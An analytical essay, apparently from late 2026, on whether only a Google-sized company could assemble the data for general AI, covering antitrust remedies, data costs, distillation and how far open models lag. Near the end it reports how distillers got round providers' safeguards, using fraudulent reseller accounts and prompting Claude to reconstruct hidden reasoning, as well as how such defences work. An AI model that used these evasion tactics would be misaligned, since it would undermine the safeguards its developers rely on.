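A US court found in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, and issued its final judgment in December 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Google must give "qualified competitors" certain data from its index of web pages, and records of which links people click and how long they hover over them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. It must also supply competitors with search results for a time, but they can't use those results to train large language models, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's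 *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

The European Union's order of July 2026 likewise requires Google to share search data with rivals but does not allow them to train general models on it. These measures give some help to companies building search engines, but little direct help to those trying to build general intelligence. The measures could still help the latter indirectly, because a model that looks things up depends on the quality of its search engine.

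Critics doubt that the American measures will achieve even their narrower aim. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre that studied possible remedies, warned that the court had narrowed the proposed data sharing so much that it might not work. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that the judge was wrong to dismiss Google's data advantage in training language models, and that no AI competitor has a customer base near Google's in size. If so, the remedy barely reduces the advantage that matters most to the claim. Turley's testimony suggests that the judge had a point, at least about click data.

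### Why more private text might change little

Some industry observers think Google's private text hardly matters, because developers' needs grow so fast that even a large store runs out quickly. The 20-token rule lets us check this. Suppose developers have 100 trillion tokens of distinct public text worth training on, and Google alone can add 10 trillion more. The extra text would let Google use 21% more computing power for training, which is about six weeks of growth if computing power increases fivefold each year. If Google could add 100 trillion tokens, it would gain about ten months.

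A ten-month advantage could matter a great deal in a close race, but it wouldn't leave only one company able to finish. Google would also have to reach that figure with text its rivals lack. The books and a year of transcripts come to 8 trillion tokens at most, and some of that is public. Messages could supply far more, but Google has said it doesn't train Gemini on people's Gmail.

The calculation covers only the quantity of text. Ten trillion tokens that showed skilled people at work, with their mistakes and corrections, could be far more useful than another ten trillion tokens of web pages. The case for Google is therefore stronger if it rests on video and on what people do inside its products. But that case is also less certain, because it depends on learning methods that don't yet work well and on permissions that Google mostly doesn't have.

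### Who has led

Google has not always led in AI, which suggests that holding the most data is not enough. It had its search engine, video site and email service years before OpenAI existed, and its researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. But OpenAI, which had none of these products, built the language models that led the field.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI held the top score with GPT-4 in March 2023 (125.8), o1 in December 2024 (142.3), GPT-5 in August 2025 (150) and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (167). This isn't a complete list of records, and other companies' models may have led between those dates, but Google's holdings didn't give it a lasting lead over these three and a half years.

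Google remains one of the few companies whose models are close to the best. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, ranked two Anthropic models first and second on its index. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model on 30 September and initially restricted access.

This record is strong evidence against the idea that the largest store of data decides the race, but weaker evidence against the claim itself, which is about general or superhuman intelligence. No company has demonstrably built that, and a company can lead for years with a method that falls short of it. The leaders' success shows that a company can reach the front without owning a search engine or a video site, but not that a small firm could do the same, because the leaders also needed enormous computing power.

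The record is also evidence only about the data Google trained on, which is much less than the data it holds. When a government lawyer asked Collins how much more data the search division had than DeepMind had trained on, he said he didn't know. If DeepMind can't say what the search division holds, Google may not be getting the full benefit of either division. Google's promises to customers also prevent it from training on some of what it holds. Its rivals never had that material, so they aren't tempted to use it.

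Indexes like Epoch AI's rely heavily on tests of mathematics, programming and written knowledge. Google's private holdings should help least in these subjects, because much of the best data is public, or experts can be paid to write it. Tests of practical skills would better show whether those holdings matter. If methods for learning from video improve and Google's models then become much better than others at repairing machines or guiding a robot's hands, that will be the first strong evidence that only a giant could assemble the data. If a company without a video library keeps up, it will be hard to identify any Google holding that is essential to building general intelligence.

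## What data costs beside computing power

A company without Google's records can still hire people to produce data, buy it from whoever holds it, or generate it with its own models. These all cost money, but a leading laboratory spends far more on computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing power and infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The remaining $5.3 billion or so covered everything else, including salaries, marketing and all the data it bought.

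Anthropic disclosed these figures in the prospectus for its public share offering, and US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in such a document. Spending on data is much less certain because the leading laboratories don't publish a separate figure for it. The estimates come from suppliers, investors and leaked plans.

### What expert data costs

The broadest estimate is that laboratories spent more than $10 billion on training data in one year, apparently 2025, and that about five companies paid the vast majority of it. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, attributes this figure to investors and industry insiders and calls it rough. The reported growth of Mercor, a data supplier, makes the scale plausible. In Sequoia Capital's interview with Mercor's head, the host said the firm's annual revenue rate had grown from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four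 months. However, a revenue rate only projects recent sales over a full year, and the host's figures were unaudited.

Prices for individual tasks are better established, because buyers and sellers agree on them. For *State of RL envs*, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment suppliers and AI laboratories. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. A basic copy of a website for models to practise on costs about $20,000. One person put a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace messaging service, at about $300,000. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of the cheaper copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. At $20,000 each, 500 copies would have cost only $10 million.

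Estimates of a single laboratory's budget differ far more. The technology news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year. Both figures could be right, because the higher one was a plan and the lower one covers only some suppliers. OpenAI forecast internally that acquiring data would cost $500 million in one year and less in later years, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. That decline now looks doubtful, since Barber and Denain found that spending on environments was growing rapidly.

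A larger budget doesn't guarantee more good data. One supplier told Barber and Denain that finding experts wasn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work was. A laboratory researcher worried about contractors who secretly had a language model do the work. Some fields do lack experts, as McIntyre's shortage of red teamers shows, but in others a laboratory may have both the money and the experts and still struggle to produce reliable tasks.

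### Licences and settlements

Laboratories also pay for existing text, although few prices are public. Reddit, the discussion site, said in its 2024 prospectus that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that year that OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, for the work of several large newsrooms. Part of that would be in credits for OpenAI's products.

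Copyright claims can cost much more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covers nearly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. The total is about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing power that year.

The settlement doesn't set a price for training on books, because Anthropic was liable for keeping pirated copies. The judge, William Alsup, had already ruled that the training itself was fair use under US copyright law, and that the company could buy printed books and scan them. At $20 each, 500,000 printed books would cost $10 million, plus the scanning, which a start-up with ordinary funding could afford. But this was one trial judge's ruling, and the cost would be very different if higher courts decided that training requires a licence.

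### The ratio of data to computing power

A frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so one chip would need about 350 million hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $700 million.

The final training run is only a small part of the cost. OpenAI projected internally that it would spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and could spend $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Its audited accounts for 2025, which unnamed people confirmed to the Financial Times, show total spending of about $34 billion, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit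 $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

The table compares these bills with the estimates for data. The years and companies don't always match, so the percentages are only approximate.

| Spending on data | Amount per year | Computing bill | Data as a percentage of computing | Basis for the data figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding and computer-use environments | Tens of millions | $7.33 billion, Anthropic, 2025 | About 1% or less | Investor's estimate |
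| OpenAI's acquisition of data | $500 million | $9 billion, OpenAI's training, 2025 | 6% | Internal forecast, reported by the press |
| Environments Anthropic discussed buying | $1 billion | $7.33 billion, Anthropic, 2025 | 14% | Reported discussions |
| Average for the five largest buyers | $2 billion | $9 billion, OpenAI's training, 2025 | 22% | Rough estimate by insiders |
| Everything Anthropic paid for except computing | $5.3 billion | $7.33 billion, Anthropic, 2025 | 73% | Prospectus |

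The last row is an upper limit because it includes the pay of all Anthropic staff. Purchased data therefore probably costs between 1% and 22% as much as computing power.

Laboratories also use computing power to make data. According to Transformer, some people guess this takes about 20% of a laboratory's computing power. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. A fifth of $5.93 billion is about $1.2 billion in six months, or $2.4 billion a year. If Anthropic also spent $1 billion a year on environments, its data would cost a little over a third as much as the rest of its research computing. A laboratory's largest data expense may therefore be the computing power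 it uses to generate data.

Generated data can be very cheap for an outsider. *Writing-RL* (2025), an academic project that trained models to write long texts, reports spending $608.71 on the model-written reference answers in its training set. More than half went to Anthropic for one Claude model. The price was low because other companies had already paid to train the models that wrote the answers.

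After the first quarter of 2026, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in capital spending planned for that year by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The insiders' $10 billion for data is 1.4% of that. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years, and much of that equipment serves cloud customers who don't train models.

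### Why more data needs more computing power

Computing power also limits how much expert data is worth buying. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of training on one task, using xAI's price at the time of $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4. In Mechanize's experience, an attempt at a difficult task took about 100,000 tokens, or $1.50. It expected attempts to become five times as long within a year, which would raise the cost of each to $7.50. If a model works on a task five times during training and makes 64 attempts each time, the total is $2,400.

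On these figures, a laboratory that spent $1 billion on tasks at $200 each would get 5 million tasks and need $12 billion of computing power to train on them. At $2,000 each, it would get 500,000 tasks and need $1.2 billion of computing power. Mechanize therefore argues that buying cheap, careless tasks is a false economy. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells expensive tasks, but the arithmetic supports it as long as models learn more from the costlier tasks.

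The $2,400 estimate could be much too high because it uses a retail price. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of every dollar it earns after paying to serve its customers, so generating tokens may cost a laboratory far less than it charges for them. The retail price is the right measure only if the laboratory could otherwise have sold the same computing time. Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more computing power than it had, so $2,400 may be a fair estimate for Anthropic.

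### The cost of paying every writer

These bills leave out most of the text, which developers copied from the web for almost nothing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write that text from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that a person writes 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thought, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a thousand words cost about $2.14 and a 70,000-word novel costs about $150.

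Even so, for every model in the study, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten developers. It exceeded a tenth of revenue for eight of them and all of it for three.

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which would cost about $58 billion by the same method. Kandpal and Raffel chose their assumptions to make the estimate low. By their method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition actually cost $32 million before printing. At that actual cost per word, 27 trillion words would cost about $22 trillion, nearly a fifth of the world's annual economic output.

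No developer would pay what it would cost to replace the text, because the text already exists and its writers could license it to every developer at once. Developers would also buy less of it and use it more intensively. Kandpal and Raffel call for research on "price-optimal" models, whose developers would divide a fixed budget between data and computing power to get the best result.

Using five models, Kim and colleagues made 200 million tokens as useful as 750 million. Paying writers $3.85 an hour for the extra 550 million tokens would cost about $880,000, while the computation for all five models would cost about $200 at the H100 price above. The gap would be narrower for a large model, since each pass over the text would cost more, but a developer who had to pay writers would clearly train very differently from one who copies text for free.

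Assembling pre-training data has mostly meant copying and filtering what other people wrote, and small groups have done that well. If developers had to pay every writer, only the richest could afford today's quantities, and the case that the work requires a Google-sized company would be much stronger. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge that compulsory payment might entrench monopolies, and suggest that smaller developers could pay through royalties on later revenue. Expert tasks are different, because somebody has to pay to produce them under any copyright law.

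### Why the same data is worth more to a large company

A set of training tasks costs the same to make whether the finished model has a thousand users or a billion. Suppose a laboratory pays $10 million for 10,000 tasks and $24 million to train on them. The total comes to 34 cents per user with 100 million users, but $34 per user with 1 million. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), argue that these economies of scale could concentrate the market in fewer hands. So could economies of scope, which arise because one general model can serve many industries. However, they describe competition among the leading developers as fierce, so the tendency they expected toward concentration had not yet prevailed.

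Companies can get data from their users. When a programmer rejects a model's suggestion and writes something better, the model's developer gains an example of a mistake and its correction. This can improve the product and attract more programmers, who then produce more data. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, which makes a programming tool, as a company that can turn its users' data into training tasks. Cursor is much smaller than Google, but it can do this because its users do the right kind of work.

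A rich laboratory can also pay to keep data from its rivals. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones. That price seems fair, because a supplier would earn roughly as much by selling the same task to each of the five or so largest buyers. For 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each, exclusivity would raise the price from $100 million to at least $400 million, and a competitor could still commission similar tasks from another supplier. When sales aren't exclusive, smaller laboratories benefit because they can buy tasks that larger buyers have helped to fund.

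Meta went further and bought into a supplier. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale also worked for Meta's competitors, who now had reason to worry that Meta would learn from their orders what they were training. Scale lost key contracts with Google and OpenAI, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). SemiAnalysis says customers had already begun to favour other suppliers, such as Surge, and counts more than 35 companies founded to sell environments. The deal cost Meta more than the insiders' estimate of a whole year's spending on data, but it did not cut Meta's rivals off from experts.

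Computing power is harder to replace. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over seven to ten years. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has therefore committed to spend about three times as much with each company as that company may invest in it in total.

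In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on these two partnerships and on Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that such deals could restrict other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and make it costly for an AI company to change its cloud provider. The provider could also learn technical and business secrets that its competitors can't see. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Google's power over a rival such as Anthropic thus comes at least partly from its chips and money, which it would still have if it owned no search records.

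### How OpenAI and Anthropic got in

OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, both without large holdings of data. They could copy public text for free, and investors paid for their computers. CNA credits Anthropic's rise to an early focus on training its models for coding. Anthropic was still a young company when it made this good choice about which data mattered. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

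Anthropic also used little of its investors' money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to passages of the prospectus quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic spent far more than the $9.4 billion difference, but its customers' payments covered much of the cost, and by renting computers it left Amazon, Google and others to pay for building data centres.

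This is good evidence that data did not keep new companies out, but weaker evidence that a new company could enter today. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and already knew how to train a leading model, and they started when doing so was far cheaper. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars for training GPT-4, compared with roughly $700 million for a run the size of Grok 4's. The $1.1 billion that Silver raised for Ineffable Intelligence shows that investors will still back a newcomer with a famous founder, but one run of that size would leave the company only about $400 million for everything else, including staff and failed experiments.

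The leaders plan to spend much more. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. OpenAI was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on computing through 2030, according to CGTN (2026), and The Decoder cites internal documents that put training alone at nearly $440 billion by then. A newcomer wouldn't have to match these totals, because much of the money will go towards serving customers, but it would still need billions of dollars before it had many customers.

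For companies that use present methods, capital is now a much higher barrier than data. A firm that starts out smaller than Google can still raise enough money if investors believe in it. Press reports put Anthropic's expected stock market value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. It became a giant by building leading models, contrary to the claim's assumption that a company must be a giant first. But investors' money can't buy records whose owners refuse to sell, or judgements that nobody knows how to label. If general intelligence turns out to require those, we can infer little from the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic about who could build it, because neither company has yet had to obtain them.

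## The case that others can follow: copying, buying and open data

A company that follows the leader can avoid many of the leader's costs. Once a laboratory sells access to a model, other developers can collect the model's answers and train their own models on them. They can also buy training tasks from the same suppliers, and download text and tasks that universities, non-profit institutes and companies publish for free. On this view, one of the largest laboratories might be the first to assemble the data for general intelligence, but others would soon have much of it unless that laboratory kept its model off the market.

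### How one model learns from another

Distillation, as AI developers now use the word, usually takes four steps:

1. The developer chooses prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as thousands of programs with bugs to fix.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, responds to them. The developer collects its answers and, where possible, the reasoning that led to them.
3. The developer filters the results. A verifier can discard wrong answers in mathematics or code, while other subjects need a rubric or a model as grader.
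4. A weaker model, the student, trains on what is left by predicting the teacher's text token by token.

In the original, more exact sense of distillation, the student model learned the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible next token. After "She put the kettle on and waited for it to", a teacher might give "boil" a probability of 0.8 and "whistle" 0.1, so the student would learn that both make sense. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that public interfaces don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so a competitor would see only the word "boil".

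Even the cruder method can work very well. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that the company had checked, and trained smaller open-weight models on them. One of these, a Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's answers.

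Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data needed to distill R1 at around 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly $1,000 of H100 time at $2 an hour. Distillation was cheap because it added a skill to a model that Alibaba had already pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. That pre-training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1.

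The student's size matters too. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell much further behind R1 on harder problems. It scored 83.9% on MATH, where R1 scored 97.3%, but only 28.9% on the more difficult AIME.

Developers also distill other companies' models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a larger Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could make developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

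### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3.

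In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a Claude model that was almost seven months older.

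A lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for open-weight models from most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly rates the model level with a closed model from four months earlier on hacking and one from six months earlier overall.

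The lag in hacking may have stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far behind the leading American models.

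Several of the followers are large firms. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight and came from five Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Two of the companies were Tencent, one of the world's largest internet firms, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars. The other three, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, are much smaller, as is Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is also very large, and both Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. In September, Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44. The leading closed model, from Anthropic, scored 58.

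The smaller companies are the better evidence that others can follow. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet Z.ai's models have since come within months of the leading models on many tests.

### What a short lag says about data

Patel also takes the short lag as evidence that data is the main driver of progress. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he argues that a laggard can copy data through a rival's public interface, but can't copy the settings, training tricks and small design improvements behind the rival's model. If those mattered most, he reasons, catching up would be hard, but it is relatively easy.

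One difficulty is that a model's answers reflect everything that went into it, technique as well as data. Suppose a laboratory discovers a trick that makes its model much better at mathematics with no new data, and it sells the model but keeps the trick secret. A competitor could train on the better answers and catch up quickly without ever learning the trick, even though the advance came from technique.

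Methods also spread more easily than Patel assumes. DeepSeek published GRPO, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Knowing that something is possible probably helps competitors decide where to put their effort. Even so, MiniMax and Z.ai used much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still had a lot to work out for themselves.

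Staff who change jobs can take ideas with them, but this does less to explain why smaller companies keep up, because the richest laboratories can hire people away from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A researcher who moves would also know which tasks the old employer bought and how it graded them, so even if job changes fully explained how smaller companies catch up, they wouldn't show whether data or technique mattered more.

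Computing power is a stronger rival explanation. Epoch AI considers it the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and guesses that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has too. But a rough calculation suggests this can't be the whole explanation. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a company with a tenth of the leaders' supply needs about 17 months to reach their present level. To be only four months behind, it must get about six times as much from each unit of computing power as the leaders did four months ago. If the true lag is nine months, the factor is about three.

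The best training runs show savings of this size. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, with about an eleventh of the operations. Distillation could explain much of this difference in computing power, since Epoch AI thinks it can reduce what a follower needs several-fold. Better methods that became public between the two releases could also explain some of the difference.

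Preparation for well-known tests may partly explain why open models score close to closed ones. *How far behind are open models* set score thresholds on 17 tests, usually every 5%, and counted the months between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open one. Across about 110 such comparisons, open models were roughly four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

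Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the lag better. The difference may overstate the effect of such training, because the two groups of tests cover different subjects. Testers also often run open models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. Still, if the longer lag is more accurate, followers need about twice as long as Patel assumes. In the same analysis, the lag appears to have been shortest around the release of R1 and to have grown since.

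Patel's evidence therefore shows more clearly that a lead is hard to keep than what the lead consists of. It still weakens the second half of the claim, because a giant that assembled the right data would give away much of that data's value by selling the model.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so they allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

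MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges on a wider range of skills. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, but Anthropic says it used some of them to have Claude grade answers against a rubric. If so, DeepSeek was copying labels as well as answers, and a follower may not need to know how to label a task if a leader's model can grade the answers.

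Lambert accepts that the copying happened but doubts that it was decisive. He estimates in Interconnects that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, the written answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens. He thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. He adds that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so a company still needs skill to use what it copies.

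None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot has since denied that it developed its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet. Alibaba didn't respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which quoted a former head of a Chinese AI research institute calling the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

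*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and said a core group of those users could be attributed to people connected with Moonshot. Earlier that month, several US agencies had accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said American companies use the same technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

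Nobody outside the companies can check most of this, because the accusers haven't published account records and the accused haven't published their training data. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It supports limits on chip sales to China, and it argues that Chinese progress seems to prove the limits have failed only because people overlook the copying. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. The Straits Times cited two people familiar with Chinese developers' work who said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The calculation above is consistent with either account.

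### Open data, open tasks and shared suppliers

A developer can also start from data that others give away. Common Crawl, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC contain trillions of tokens of web text, much of it already filtered. A small group that uses them doesn't need to run its own crawler or work out which text to keep.

The makers of a "fully open" model publish its training data and code as well as its weights, so anyone can see what data they collected and how they labelled it. Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is one of the strongest fully open models. Its larger version has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens.

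That is impressive for a non-profit institute, but the comparison is among fairly small models. Training the larger version took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a four-hundredth of Grok 4's total. The project also relied on large organisations. Some of Olmo 3's training data came from other models, and Lambert says in Interconnects that the team made synthetic data using millions of chip-hours on an American government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits. Olmo 3 shows that knowledge of which data to use can become public, but not that an institute of this kind could afford to apply that knowledge at the frontier.

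Researchers also publish training environments. SWE-smith, a 2025 project from Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, turned 128 public code projects into about 50,000 bug-fixing tasks with tests. The project used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attempt some of them, kept the records of about 5,000 successful attempts, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on those records. The trained model solved 40.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Open tasks and distillation work well together because the tasks supply the prompts and the tests filter out failed attempts. But software tasks are unusually easy to share, and no comparable public collection covers, for example, negotiations or hospital work.

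When public tasks run out, developers can buy more. Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier laboratories, as Transformer reports, so no single customer owns the expertise behind them. Even a supplier that makes different tasks for each customer learns from every project what is difficult for current models and how they cheat, and it can apply those lessons for the next customer. A laboratory can pay several times the usual price for exclusive tasks, but it can't easily stop the supplier's staff from using what they have learned.

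### Where copying stops

A follower can copy only what a leader has already built. If no company has data that teaches a model to run a business for ten years, nobody can get that skill by collecting another model's answers. Copying therefore doesn't show that a small company could be the first to build a general intelligence.

Student models sometimes surpass their teacher models. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had trained it on Opus's outputs. A student model can also learn from several teachers and then improve further through its own practice. But Anthropic had its own models and staff to work with, and a competitor that sees only finished answers would find it harder to surpass the teacher.

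Reinforcement learning is also hard to copy, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert notes in Interconnects that generating those attempts takes most of the computing power the method uses, and another model's attempts can't replace them. The model being copied can still invent the tasks, and Anthropic says distillers try to use it to generate the tens of thousands that such training needs, as well as answers to train on directly. But the follower has to supply its own computing power and solve many of the engineering problems itself.

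Laboratories have made copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning. A competitor learns very little from a single number given as the answer to a difficult problem, but the reasoning might contain thousands of tokens that show how to reach it. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning models, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. Distillers look for ways around this. Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the thinking that might have produced them.

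Newer defences may work better. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, passes requests that look like distillation to a weaker model and informs the user, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but this estimate excludes any copying that the company fails to detect. IBTimes UK cites reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by turning to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences were reportedly looser. If the reports are right, one company's defences achieve little as long as another sells a model that is nearly as good. The reports rest mainly on anonymous sources, and no public evidence confirms them.

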